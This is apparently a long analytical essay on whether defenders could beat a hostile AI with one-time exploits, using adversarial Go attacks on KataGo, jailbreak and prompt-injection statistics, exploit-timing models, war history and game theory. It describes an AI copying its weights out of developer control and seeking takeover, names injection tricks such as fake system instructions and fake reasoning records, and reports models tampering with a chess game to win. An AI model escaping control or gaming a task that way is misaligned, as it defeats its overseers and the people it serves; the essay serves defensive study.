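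In that test, an attack trained against the latest network also worked well on a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not on a much earlier one. An attack that beat the much earlier network worked poorly on both later ones. The researchers concluded that different versions have their own weaknesses.

Defenders would work in that second direction, from weaker systems to stronger ones, so the failure there is discouraging. But the adversary that beat the early network was near the start of its own training and may have learned only crude tricks, so the result isn't conclusive. A developer could run a better test by training a strong attack against every version except the newest, trying it on the newest, and repeating this with each release. After a few releases, the developer would have a rough idea of how long exploits last.

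All of this assumes that the developer still controls its computers and records when the conflict begins, and that the AI hasn't tampered with them. Defenders outside the developer would have much less access. They might only be able to send the AI questions and read its answers, and a hostile AI could stop answering.

### When the copy no longer matches

If an AI copies its own weights to computers outside the developer's control, the developer at first has an exact copy of its opponent, which is better than anything the professionals had against Libratus. The copy becomes less useful if the escaped AI trains further or is modified. If the escaped AI designs its own successor, the defenders might have a copy of an AI that no longer exists anywhere else.

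Wang and colleagues' original attack on the Go AI KataGo stopped winning after KataGo's developers added a tiny share of positions with ring-shaped groups of stones to its training. Wang and colleagues got the attack working again only by training it further against the changed networks. Defenders who had lost access to the modified AI couldn't retrain their exploit this way.

The escaped AI might also behave differently without any change to its weights. A current language model's behavior depends heavily on its instructions, its tools and its records of earlier work. A developer with an exact copy of the escaped AI's weights might know none of these.

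More practice on the old copy doesn't help with this. Let p be the exploit's success rate against a system that has the weakness, and q the chance that the real opponent still has it. If the exploit never works without the weakness, then

$$\text{chance of success} = q \times p$$

If an exploit wins 97 percent of a thousand practice games, defenders can estimate p to within about one percentage point, but they learn nothing about q. If q is 50 percent, the exploit will work a little less than half the time, however well they have rehearsed it. They can learn about q only by testing how well exploits carry over from one system to another.

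### From one Go program to another

Wang and colleagues tested their adversary, without retraining it, on two other superhuman Go programs. It won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. A defender could not rely on an attack that wins so rarely. But the adversary loses to amateurs, so it should have won almost no games without a real weakness to exploit.

The test was also hard for the adversary because its search still predicted KataGo's replies, so Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo kept playing moves it hadn't predicted. The adversary's low win rates therefore don't show that these programs were much better than KataGo at judging rings.

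Humans had more success. Kellin Pelrine beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and other players have used cyclic attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, Sai and Tencent's FineArt. The players didn't have the programs' weights or large numbers of games to learn from. Wang and colleagues pointed out that someone could therefore develop an attack on an open program and use it on a closed one.

Against programs other than KataGo, people did better than the adversary because they had learned the idea behind the attack and could adjust it when an opponent made an unexpected move. The adversary had learned the idea along with detailed expectations about KataGo that were wrong for those programs. Defenders would therefore benefit from finding out why an exploit works before relying on it against a system they haven't tested.

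Pelrine understood the weakness but still needed many attempts to beat the version of KataGo that had trained on ring positions. That version was still weak against rings, but the old way of exploiting this no longer worked reliably. A weakness that outlasts any particular exploit suits a defender who can survive a few losses.

The programs in these tests were also very similar to one another. All had learned mainly by playing themselves, and most used the same type of network. A hostile AI might be about as similar to a system its developer had studied if it descended from that system, but it might not be if it had redesigned itself from scratch.

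### From one language model to another

Language models offer a separate test because people have tried the same attacks on many of them. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give an answer its developers trained it to refuse. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), Rico Angell, Jannik Brinkmann and He He tried 33 jailbreaks on 20 models with public weights. A jailbreak that worked on one model was more likely to work on another if it worked strongly on the first, and if the two models represented harmless prompts in similar ways.

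The researchers then made some models more similar by training one to imitate another's harmless answers, and jailbreaks transferred better afterwards. This suggests that similarity causes the transfer. That should encourage defenders who have an old copy of a stolen model, at least until the thief or the AI itself has changed the stolen copy a great deal.

Jailbreaks that asked a model to play a character also carried over to other models much more often than those that hid the request in a cipher. Most language models have learned to play characters, whereas a cipher attack relies on a quirk of one model. Similarly, in Go, the idea of the ring attack carried over better than the adversary's detailed predictions about KataGo.

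Jailbreaking a model is very different from winning a conflict, though. A jailbreak only has to make the model produce forbidden text, and an attacker can usually try again if it fails.

### Shin Jin-seo's month of preparation

Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human Go player, took a two-stone handicap, worth an estimated 18 points, in his three games against KataGo in July 2026. He planned to avoid fighting and protect his lead rather than exploit a blind spot. He told reporters beforehand that humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game".

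The plan failed on KataGo's second move. KataGo placed a stone three spaces from one of Shin's, where human players would normally have chosen one of two other moves. According to Son Min-ho, who covered the game for the Korea JoongAng Daily, Shin thought the move might have lost KataGo about a point. But Shin also said it made "all of my preparation over the past month useless". He never got the kind of game he wanted and resigned after 245 moves, nearly 29 points behind.

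In the second game, KataGo opened with a long, complicated sequence that professionals have learned from Go programs over the past decade. The Korea JoongAng Daily reported that Shin knew the sequence and played more than 50 moves of it without a mistake. By the end of it, a quarter of the board was settled. Shin later dropped his plan to avoid fighting. After checking that he had enough time left to work through the consequences, he cut a large group of KataGo's stones in two. He won by 4.5 points.

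He won the third game by 11.5 points, and computer analysis never put his chances below 95 percent. The Korea Times reported that he had spent months studying KataGo. Even so, he said afterwards that he couldn't be confident of beating it consistently with two stones.

Shin won this handicap match by playing very well from a large head start, not by using an exploit. If the handicap was worth 18 points, KataGo gained about 13 points on him in the second game and 6 or 7 in the third, so it was still the stronger player in both games it lost. Shin said KataGo's weakness is that it doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. That might help a human who starts ahead, but not in an even game, where KataGo would seldom be behind.

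The match shows that a single unusual choice can make preparation useless if it relies on the opponent making particular choices. KataGo is free to download, so Shin had ample opportunity to rehearse, but one slightly inferior move took the game outside what he knew. His preparation depended on KataGo choosing particular moves, whereas Pelrine's depended on KataGo misjudging a type of position, which he could steer the game toward from many different openings.

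Shin also recovered within days, perhaps partly because KataGo returned to a sequence he had studied. A hostile AI would have no reason to do that.

### A captured fighter plane

Militaries have long rehearsed against captured equipment. In one of the best-known cases, a Japanese pilot tried to land his damaged Zero fighter on Akutan Island in Alaska in June 1942. The plane flipped and killed him, but it was mostly intact. The US Navy found it the following month, shipped it to San Diego and repaired it. Eddie Sanders, a Navy test pilot, flew it 24 times that September and October.

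The Zero was extremely maneuverable at low speeds, and American pilots who tried to out-turn it tended to lose. Sanders found that its controls stiffened above about 200 knots, so it rolled slowly, especially to the right. Its engine also cut out when the pilot pushed the nose down sharply, because the carburetor stopped supplying fuel. According to Sanders, the Navy then advised pilots with a Zero behind them to dive steeply, build up speed and roll hard to the right.

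This was a full exploit. It didn't require a better plane, and it worked against other Zeros of that model because they had the same controls and the same kind of carburetor. Japan couldn't change those planes quickly, but it already had a newer version with shorter wings that rolled better, so even in this case the copy was starting to go out of date.

The Americans also rehearsed during the war. Defenders don't need to find every exploit before a conflict starts if they can survive long enough to study their opponent. Against an AI, this would depend on how quickly the conflict moved and whether the defenders could capture anything worth studying.

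Tests of the captured Zero mostly explained and refined what American pilots were already learning through heavy losses. Combat had taught them to dive away from Zeros. At the Battle of Midway, before anyone found the plane on Akutan, they had also used a tactic in which pairs of fighters crossed paths to protect each other.

The tests also covered only the plane, not the pilot. A Japanese pilot who realized what the Americans were doing could break off the chase, but he couldn't fix his carburetor in the air. An AI might be able to change its software almost as easily as its tactics. The buildings, chips and power lines it runs on would be more like the Zero, because they would be hard to change during a fight.

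### A war game with a scripted ending

Sixty years later, the US military ran a rehearsal that shows how organizers can spoil one. Millennium Challenge 2002 was a three-week exercise that cost about $250 million and combined computer simulation with live forces. Blue, the American side, faced Red, a weaker opponent in the Persian Gulf region. Retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded Red.

Van Riper expected Blue to listen to his communications, so he sent orders by motorcycle courier. When Blue's fleet approached, he struck first with a large salvo of missiles and a swarm of small boats. In the simulation, the attack sank 16 American ships, including an aircraft carrier.

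The organizers put the ships back and tightened the rules. They told Red to switch on its air-defense radars, which made the radars easy to find, and forbade it to shoot at aircraft bringing in Blue's troops. Blue won, and US Joint Forces Command, which ran the exercise, acknowledged in its final report that the restrictions on Red had eventually led to a scripted outcome and guaranteed a Blue victory.

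The organizers did this because thousands of troops were waiting to take part in live exercises, and the command wanted to test several new ideas that it couldn't test if the war ended in the first few days. People who rehearse a conflict with an AI would feel the same pressure. If the AI's side wins on the first morning with a move nobody planned for, they will be tempted to rule that move out and carry on. The rest of the exercise would then measure how well the defenders do against an AI that follows the organizers' rules.

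Van Riper's success still gives some support to the hopeful argument, since a weaker side found a serious weakness without a copy of its opponent to practice on. But he had spent his career in the American military and knew how it expected to fight, and few people could say they know an AI that well. The organizers also changed the rules before the fleet faced him again, so nobody found out whether the surprise would have worked on an opponent that had already seen it.

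## What could an exploit win if it works only once?

People fighting a hostile AI might get only one chance to use an exploit, because an AI that survived the attack could fix the weakness. The value of that chance depends on how likely the exploit is to succeed and what success would gain them. An exploit could work almost every time and gain very little, or it could be unlikely to work but end the conflict if it did.

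### One attempt or a hundred

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts don't affect one another. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If an exploit works in 5 percent of attempts, the chance that it works at least once is 40 percent in ten attempts and 99.4 percent in a hundred. An attacker who gets only one attempt will therefore probably fail with an exploit that would almost certainly succeed if they could keep trying.

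Security researchers measure something similar for AI agents, which are AI systems that can take actions such as running code or sending messages. A prompt injection is a malicious instruction hidden in something the agent reads while it works, such as an email. The security firm Gray Swan tested strong prompt injections on Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from November 2025. A single attempt succeeded nearly 5 percent of the time, so the results are a convenient check on the formula. The observed rates come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*:

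| Attempts | Formula with p = 4.7% | Observed success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula is roughly right for ten attempts but much too optimistic for a hundred, probably because some situations are easier to attack than others. The first few attempts succeed in the easy ones, and most later attempts are made in situations where the attack hardly ever works.

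Anthropic published a more detailed example in July 2026 in the system card (the safety report released with a new model) for its model Claude Opus 5. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54 percent) succeeded, all in the same scenario. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of succeeding, about nine scenarios would have had at least one success.

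An attacker with a single try would therefore have had a 7.5 percent chance in that scenario and, as far as the test could show, no chance in the other thirteen. An attacker who can choose when to use that try could do much better than the average rate.

Attackers' chances have also fallen quickly. In February 2026, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8 percent of the time in a computer-use test without added safeguards, and the rate reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt, VentureBeat reported. The comparison with Opus 5 is rough because the attacks may have changed between the two tests. Anthropic has stopped using an older Gray Swan benchmark, which it reported at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, because its models had scored at or near the best possible result for several releases. On the replacement, attackers beat Opus 5 in 0.2 percent of single attempts and 2.0 percent of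 the time within 15 attempts. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1 and 20.0 percent.

These conditions are still easier than those a real attacker would face. Anthropic pointed out that the automated attacker could practice directly on the test scenarios, whereas real attackers don't know exactly what they are facing and are more likely to be noticed if they try repeatedly.

The model in such a test also doesn't learn from failed attacks, as a hostile AI probably would. If the first attempt has a 5 percent chance of success and each failure halves the chance of the next, an attacker who tries forever has less than a 10 percent chance of ever succeeding.

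### Better attacks, and several at once

Attackers who can't repeat an attempt can try to make the first one better. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed to make AI agents break their rules in simulated settings, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. It was the largest public contest of this kind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts on agents built from 22 language models. Roughly 62,000 (3.4 percent) succeeded, and every model eventually failed on every type of behavior the contestants targeted.

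The organizers then selected 4,700 of the most effective attacks and ran them on 19 models. A single one of these attacks produced a violation for between 20 and 60 percent of the target behaviors, depending on the model. For most models, ten attacks brought the figure close to 100 percent. These rates are higher than 3.4 percent partly because the organizers chose attacks that had already worked, often on the same models. But the attacks also did well on models that hadn't been in the contest. Defenders can therefore make up for some of the attempts they won't get during a conflict by practicing beforehand, if they have something similar enough to practice on.

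Defenders could also use several different exploits at once, so that the AI cannot learn from one before it meets the next. If they have four exploits, each with an independent 30 percent chance of working, the attempt formula gives a 76 percent chance that at least one works. The chance is lower if the exploits tend to fail for the same reason.

Now suppose that all four rely on the same flaw, that there is a 50 percent chance the AI has fixed it, and that each exploit works 60 percent of the time if it hasn't. Each exploit still has a 30 percent chance on its own. But the chance that at least one of the four works is only 49 percent, and adding more exploits of that flaw could never raise it above 50 percent.

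The contest suggests that dependence of this kind is common. The most successful tricks that Zou and colleagues described included fake system instructions, fake records of the model's own reasoning, and fake notices that a new session had started. All three pass off the attacker's text as something more trustworthy, so a developer might stop them all by teaching the model to tell reliably where each piece of text came from.

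### When to use a weapon that may not work again

Using every exploit at once also leaves nothing for later. Governments with secret ways into other countries' computers already have to decide whether to use them now or save them. In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) built a mathematical model of this decision. In their model, the owner of an exploit knows the current stakes, meaning what using it now would gain, but knows only how likely each level of stakes is in future years.

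Two more quantities describe the exploit. Its persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner doesn't use it. Its stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner does. The owner picks a threshold, T, and uses the exploit whenever the stakes reach it. The exploit's value, V, is then

$$V = \Pr(s \ge T)\,\big(G(T) + wSV\big) + \big(1 - \Pr(s \ge T)\big)\,wPV$$

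Here s is this year's stakes, G(T) is the average gain in the years when the owner uses the exploit, and w is a discount for having to wait. The first half of the equation covers years when the owner uses the exploit and may still have it afterwards, and the second half covers years when the owner holds it back. Solving for V gives

$$V = \frac{\Pr(s \ge T)\,G(T)}{(1 - wP) + \Pr(s \ge T)\,w\,(P - S)}$$

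Axelrod and Iliev illustrated this with a die roll that sets the stakes each year and a discount factor of 0.9. If persistence is 80 percent and stealth is 40 percent, the best policy is to use the exploit on a roll of 3 or more, which makes the exploit worth 5.77.

An exploit that works only once has zero stealth (S = 0). Axelrod and Iliev's formula then gives the values below. In the last column, the payoffs are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead of 1 to 6. Axelrod and Iliev used the doubling payoffs to represent international politics, where the most important events matter far more than ordinary ones.

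| Use the exploit on a roll of | Payoffs 1 to 6, P = 0.3 | Payoffs 1 to 6, P = 0.8 | Doubling payoffs, P = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | **3.50** | 3.50 | 10.50 |
| 2 or more | 3.49 | 3.79 | 11.74 |
| 3 or more | 3.30 | **3.95** | 13.16 |
| 4 or more | 2.89 | 3.91 | 14.58 |
| 5 or more | 2.24 | 3.53 | **15.38** |
| 6 only | 1.29 | 2.50 | 13.33 |

An attacker should use an exploit immediately if it is likely to stop working soon, even for a small gain. A durable exploit is worth saving, particularly if a few rare events matter much more than the rest. A one-time exploit is worth using when today's stakes are higher than wPV, the discounted value of the chance to still have it next year. In the middle column, wPV is 2.84, so the exploit is worth using for stakes of 3 but not 2.

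The model assumes that the exploit is certain to work when the owner uses it. If it works only a quarter of the time, every value in the table is a quarter as large. The best threshold stays the same, so a low chance of success is not by itself a reason to wait.

Exploits against ordinary software can last a long time. Axelrod and Iliev cited evidence that over three years, other people independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5 percent of the vulnerabilities found in two major web browsers, which would put persistence close to 1. Exploits against AI systems probably don't last as long, since developers replace their models every few months. Contests like Gray Swan's shorten the life of these exploits further by drawing more people to search for them. Axelrod and Iliev similarly concluded that when the market for software vulnerabilities leads more people to search, each vulnerability loses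 persistence and its owner should use it sooner.

Defenders have a reason to use their exploits early, because exploits are short-lived, but they have a reason to save them for an AI's attempt to take over, which would be about as rare and important as an event can be. Developers also have a good reason to fix any weakness they find in their own systems, because criminals could use it too, but once they fix it, they can no longer use it against the AI.

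Axelrod and Iliev give China's 2010 restriction on rare earth exports as an example of using a weapon too soon. Rare earths are metals needed to make electronics and cars, and China supplied 97 percent of world exports. After Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat, China stopped exporting rare earths, and Japan released him within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere so that China couldn't do it again. If China had waited, its control of the market would probably have lasted for years, and Axelrod and Iliev doubted that freeing one captain was worth using that control so soon.

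Axelrod and Iliev's model has limits that matter more in a conflict with an AI. It covers only one side's decision, and they said that a fuller treatment would let both sides attack and learn. They also acknowledged that its quantities are hard to estimate. The model assumes that the stakes vary by chance, whatever the exploit's owner does, and it leaves out cases where today's stakes depend on what happened before. But an AI that is trying to take over might grow stronger every week, so if defenders waited for the perfect moment to use the exploit, it might no longer make a difference.

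### Window

In the Second World War, Britain and Germany both had the same weapon against radar, and both held it back. In 1942, British scientists found that bundles of metal-coated paper strips, cut to about half the wavelength of an enemy radar and dropped from aircraft, filled the radar screen with false echoes. They called the strips Window, and German scientists had discovered the same thing. Each side worried that the other would copy the idea as soon as it found strips on the ground, and German commanders even restricted research on the subject in case word got out.

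Britain first used Window on the night of July 24, 1943, in a raid on Hamburg. It lost 12 of 791 bombers, or 1.5 percent, compared with about 6 percent in earlier raids on the city. Within weeks, German night fighters had adopted tactics that relied less on precise guidance from the ground. They later received a radar on a wavelength that the existing strips didn't jam, and British losses rose steeply again that winter. German bombers also dropped strips over England in October 1943, but by then Germany had too few bombers in the west to gain much from it.

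Window was easy to notice, since it fell from the sky in millions of pieces, but it went on saving bombers for months because countermeasures took time. An exploit that works until the opponent adapts could be far more valuable than one that works for a single night. In a conflict with an AI, an exploit's value would depend on how long adapting took, and changing software is usually quicker than building and installing a new radar.

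Defenders who rely on AI systems of their own would also have to fear imitation. Their systems may have the same weakness as the hostile one, particularly if they come from the same family of models. If so, using the exploit once would show the opponent how to attack the defenders' systems.

### What a success is worth

A successful cyclic attack usually decides a game of Go, and the attacker doesn't need to find and defeat other copies of KataGo. A hostile AI could have copies running in several data centers, so shutting down one of them might achieve very little. Humans, on the other hand, might not recover from a defeat. The value of one successful exploit therefore depends heavily on what the defenders are trying to do:

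| Defenders' aim | What one success has to achieve | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | Stop an attack that would have killed or disabled nearly everyone | Another attack |
| Delay | Cost the AI enough time for the defenders to do something useful | The AI recovers first |
| Contain | Confine the AI to computers that the defenders control | One copy gets out |
| Destroy | Remove every copy that could start again | One copy remains |

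Surviving an attack requires the least from any one exploit, but the defenders may have to survive many attacks. If they have a 90 percent chance of stopping each one, their chance of stopping ten in a row is only 35 percent. The attempt formula applies here too, with the AI as the side that can fail and try again. The attempts may not be independent here either, since the defenders would also learn from each attack they survived.

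Destroying the AI is hardest because the defenders would have to reach every copy before any of them changed. Identical copies share their weaknesses, so an exploit that works on one should work on all of them. But if the defenders had a 99 percent chance of reaching each copy, independently, they would have a 37 percent chance of reaching all of a hundred copies and almost no chance of reaching all of a thousand.

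Stuxnet, the most famous cyberattack on a physical target, caused a delay. It was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz while the control panel showed nothing unusual. It used four previously unknown software flaws and went undetected for 17 months. Axelrod and Iliev wrote that it disabled about 1,000 of 5,000 centrifuges and probably set the program back by about six months. That is a modest result for such an elaborate attack, but six months could be extremely valuable to people fighting an AI if they had a plan they could finish in that time.

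How much a single exploit could win also depends on the AI's goal. If its goal is only to keep running somewhere, it could lose nearly all its computers and still succeed. If its goal is to control the world, it has to defeat its opponents and then keep them from recovering, so an exploit that spoils one essential step could make the whole plan fail. The defenders would still have to deal with whatever was left of the AI, which might be more careful next time.

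### What it would take to end the conflict

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, considered how people might deal with the hardest version of the problem, an AI that has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. He chose responses that one actor could, in principle, carry out alone and quickly.

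The most violent option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear weapon detonated far above the ground produces a burst of energy that can damage electronics and power grids over a huge area. In 1962, an American test high over the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 900 miles away. Using this against an AI running on several continents would mean attacking the electrical systems that hospitals, water supplies and the defenders depend on. Some well-shielded computers might also survive.

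Another option is to shut down the internet worldwide. This might stop copies of the AI from coordinating or moving to new computers, but it wouldn't destroy them. The internet has no central switch, so the operators of tens of thousands of separate networks would all have to disconnect at about the same time. Doing so would also cut off much of the communication that people need to organize a response.

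The last option is to build specialized AI tools to fight the rogue AI. These could act as fast as it does and might do less damage, but the defenders would have to trust them in a situation nobody could fully test beforehand.

*No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (Deep News, 2025), a news summary of the study, reports that Vermeer found none of the three options reliable. All of them involve great uncertainty, serious obstacles and the risk of catastrophic side effects.

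An exploit against the AI itself might do better than any of these, because it could disable the AI without disabling everything else. Defenders would need to deliver it to every copy, possibly over the same internet they were considering shutting down. The exploit could make each copy easier to destroy, but defenders would still need to find the copies.

Defenders might not know at first that they were fighting AI. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the president's national security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. According to RAND's full report, the participants learned that AI agents were responsible only in the second turn, about a week later in the game, and the agents' motives remained unknown. Working out who was behind the attack was one of the most important needs the exercise identified. An exploit that works against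 only one AI system is useless until the defenders know which system they are facing.

### How often weaker sides have won wars

Humans have never fought a war against an AI, but they have fought many in which one side was much stronger. Arreguín-Toft studied such wars from 1800 to 1998 in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001). He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure, since powerful countries usually have commitments elsewhere, and included the war if the stronger side still had at least a five-to-one advantage.

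The weaker side won nearly 30 percent of these wars. Its success rate rose from 11.8 percent in the first half of the nineteenth century to 51.2 percent in the second half of the twentieth, according to the French Ministry of Defence's (2013) summary of his later book.

Arreguín-Toft thought strategy explained most of this. He called a strategy direct if it aimed to destroy the opponent's ability to fight, usually by attacking its armed forces, and indirect if it aimed to destroy the opponent's will to fight. A weak side facing a direct attack uses the same approach as its opponent if it fights conventional battles, and the opposite approach if it turns to guerrilla warfare. Strong sides won 76 percent of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, but weak sides won 63 percent of those in which the approaches differed.

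These figures are only partly encouraging for anyone who hopes to beat a superior opponent without becoming stronger, because weak sides rarely fought the kind of war that favored them. The French summary lists 151 wars in which the two sides' approaches matched and only 22 in which they differed. With so few cases, the weak side's true success rate when approaches differ could plausibly be anywhere from about 43 to 80 percent. Arreguín-Toft also counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side, so many of the weak side's wins might mean only that it survived.

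The weak sides usually won by making the war last. Wars in which the two sides took opposite approaches lasted 4.9 years on average, against 2.7 for the others. By then, the strong side's public or elites might tire of a war they had expected to win quickly and force their leaders to give up. The United States left Vietnam though its forces had won most of the large conventional battles. Guerrillas wear down an opponent with hundreds of small attacks, any of which can fail, so their record is weak evidence of what an exploit that works only once could win.

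An AI also seems unlikely to lose a long war in this way. It might have no public to grow tired of the fighting and no better option than to continue. Arreguín-Toft noted that guerrillas need somewhere to hide, support from the population and some restraint by the opponent. Russia took decades to defeat the Muslim tribes of the Caucasus in the nineteenth century, and did so after cutting down the forests that hid them. An AI that didn't care about human lives might show no restraint.

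It isn't clear which side would count as the weak one. At the start, humans would have all the soldiers and nearly all the territory, and the AI might hide, avoid battle and wait for its opponents to make mistakes. If so, the historical record would favor the AI more than a simple comparison of strength suggests. Later the AI might become much stronger than its opponents. Arreguín-Toft left out the few wars in which the balance of forces changed dramatically, and a war with an AI could easily be one of those.

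## What changes when no fixed rules limit either side?

On a full-size Go board, a player has at most 362 options each turn, the 361 points and a pass. Anyone preparing an exploit can therefore list every reply KataGo could make to a trap. Practice also helps, because the same position can come up again and the rules don't change between games, so a capture that worked before will still work. And KataGo can't respond to a trap by leaving the table, calling for help or attacking the person who set it.

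Some exploits depend on the rules more than others. The early pass attack on KataGo relied on one scoring rule. The ring attack doesn't, but it takes many moves to complete, and KataGo has to keep playing Go throughout.

### Moves the other side doesn't know about

Standard game theory assumes that all players know all the moves. *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (Schipper, 2021) quotes the economist George Shackle, who complained in 1972 that this assumption removes surprise, which he considered the most powerful element in war. Games with unawareness are an attempt to restore surprise. In these games, a player may not know about some of the moves and may not realize that anything is missing.

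*Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) gives a very small game as an example. Player A can go down, which ends the game, or across, which gives player B a turn. B can then go across or down.

| A's move | B's move | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | None | 1 | 1 |
| Across | Across | 0 | 2 |
| Across | Down | 2 | 3 |

If A knows the whole table, A should go across. B will then go down, because that gives B 3 instead of 2, and A will get 2. If the last row is hidden from A, going across seems to lead to 0, so A goes down and gets 1. A reasons correctly both times, but gets less the second time because it doesn't know B can go down.

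A might also know all the moves but be unsure whether B does. Let p be the probability, in A's view, that B doesn't know about going down, and assume that B goes down whenever B knows about it. Going across is then better for A on average if

$$2(1 - p) > 1$$

which means that p has to be below one half.

In this game, A's ignorance hurts both players. Schipper's main example looks more like a conflict. An employer can delegate a job to an agent or do it herself. She knows of two things the agent might do, and delegating is better for her in either case, so she delegates. But the agent has a third option she doesn't know about, which gives him 10 and her nothing, and he takes it. The next time, she knows about it and does the job herself.

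Schipper calls such games "self-destroying" because playing once destroys the loser's understanding of the game. The agent's hidden option is like an exploit that works only once. But Schipper's players care only about the current round, so his model, unlike Axelrod and Iliev's, can't show when to save a hidden move. He also proved that play in any such game can settle into a state where rational play reveals nothing new. The players may still see the game differently then, so a lull in a conflict wouldn't prove that no surprises remained.

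*Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2012) uses an example about concerts to show why not knowing about a move is different from being unable to make it. Two people, here called Ann and Ben, are choosing between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. Ann prefers Bach and Ben prefers Stravinsky, but each would rather go together than alone. Ben likes Mozart best, but the Mozart concert is in another town and he needs Ann's car to get there. If she lent it to him, they would both go to the Mozart concert, which is worth 2 to her. If she refuses, Ben can infer that she expects something better, which can only be the Bach concert with him, worth 3 to her, so he goes to hear Bach. But if Ben has never heard of the Mozart concert, he can infer nothing from Ann's failure to mention it, and he doesn't know which of the other two she will choose.

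People watching a hostile AI would have the same difficulty. If they know that it could attack a power grid and see that it hasn't, they can ask what it is doing instead, but they can't notice the absence of an attack they have never thought of.

Surprises are also easy to misread. In another example from Heifetz and colleagues, an adviser's recommendation makes sense only in a situation the decision maker has never thought of, so the decision maker concludes that the adviser is irrational. Defenders might likewise dismiss the start of an AI's attack as a malfunction, and an AI might dismiss a human exploit as a blunder.

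Halpern and Rêgo note that chess players know all the legal moves without knowing all the consequences, and suggest treating this as unawareness too. Their idea can be extended to KataGo's defeats in Go, which also has no hidden moves. The ring captures were among the moves available to KataGo's search, but it evaluated their consequences incorrectly. In a conflict without rules, both sides could still make this kind of mistake, and each could also have moves that the other didn't know were possible.

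A side that suspects there are moves it hasn't thought of can still plan for them. Halpern and Rêgo represent such a move as a "virtual" move, which the player can't describe but can roughly estimate how bad its effects would be. They suggest that this suspicion might lead one side in a war to make peace overtures, and that a player might delay a decision in the hope of learning more.

### Who would have more hidden moves?

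Yudkowsky has argued that the smarter side would benefit from the absence of fixed rules, in several short articles for Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas. In *rich domain*, he called a domain rich, relative to human intelligence, if people can't search it for all the best strategies and can't easily use what they know of how it works to rule out events. His examples run from "logical" tic-tac-toe, meaning the bare rules with no physical players, through logical chess and Go to the human brain, the internet and the real world. He ranked real-world tic-tac-toe as richer than logical Go, presumably because a player can bribe a real opponent.

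*real is rich* lists some ways to win a real game of chess. A player could annoy or drug the opponent, switch the pieces when they weren't looking, or sabotage the cameras to make it look as if they had cheated. Its formal claim is more cautious than the list. People should give at least a one-in-three chance that they can't anticipate all the strategies open to a superintelligence, unless its options are extremely narrow.

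Some strategies might be unrecognizable even to people who saw them in advance. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of someone from the tenth century who wants to cool a house. They might think of diverting a stream through the living room, but not of an air conditioner. Even with an exact blueprint, they wouldn't expect it to work until someone explained how pressure affects temperature.

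Yudkowsky gave arguments on both sides of whether a superintelligence would be this far ahead of people. Human psychology is complicated and poorly understood, and past tricks for exploiting it have often been surprising. People in every earlier century also lacked some of the physics used in later ones. On the other hand, some domains are well understood, and no ordinary chemical reaction will turn lead into gold, however clever the chemist. And if faster-than-light travel were possible, it would be even harder to explain why no aliens have turned up.

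The air conditioner is a weaker example than it looks, because twentieth-century engineers had the same kind of brain as people in the tenth century. Their advantage was a thousand more years of accumulated knowledge and the factories to use it. Yudkowsky would say that this helps his case, since something with a better brain should get even further ahead. That may eventually be right, but a hostile AI would start with roughly the knowledge and equipment that humans have, and would need time, experiments and materials to get far ahead.

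One point in Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* also helps the human side. An agent can be unpredictable without being smarter than its opponent if it searches for strategies in situations the opponent handles badly. The adversary that beat KataGo won in roughly this way, even though amateurs can beat that adversary.

### Cheating at chess

In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risky AI behavior, reported an experiment in which it told language models to win at chess against a strong chess program. Some reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they act, left the board in Yudkowsky's sense by tampering with the game instead of playing it.

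The cheating required only ordinary access to a computer. A model that could only name its next move could not have cheated. But a rehearsed trap on the chessboard might have achieved nothing against models with that access, because they could win without playing well.

The models that tampered with the game were the weaker side, although people tend to cite the result as a warning about what a superior AI might do to humans. They were much worse at chess than their opponent, which could only play chess. Acting outside the rules is most useful to the side that is losing within them, and the humans might well be that side in a conflict with a smarter AI.

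### Why Go should have been easy to defend

A conflict without rules would give each side more ways to act and an AI more ways to go wrong. Tseng and colleagues chose to test defenses in Go partly because they thought defenses were unusually likely to work there. Go programs are far better than people on average, whereas image classifiers and language models were still struggling to overtake people at the time. The attacker in Go also has only a limited set of legal moves each turn.

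Go is adversarial by design, too, so a program that trains by playing itself always faces an opponent that is trying to win. In principle, the program can also become more secure without getting worse at ordinary play, because perfect play is safe against every opponent. A spam filter, by contrast, will usually block more real mail if it is made stricter.

The defenders knew what to defend against, because people understand the ring attack well enough to teach novices how to avoid it. All three defenses still failed against new attacks. Tseng and colleagues concluded that making AI robust in other domains will take a concerted effort, and that superhuman average performance plus a few simple defenses won't be enough.

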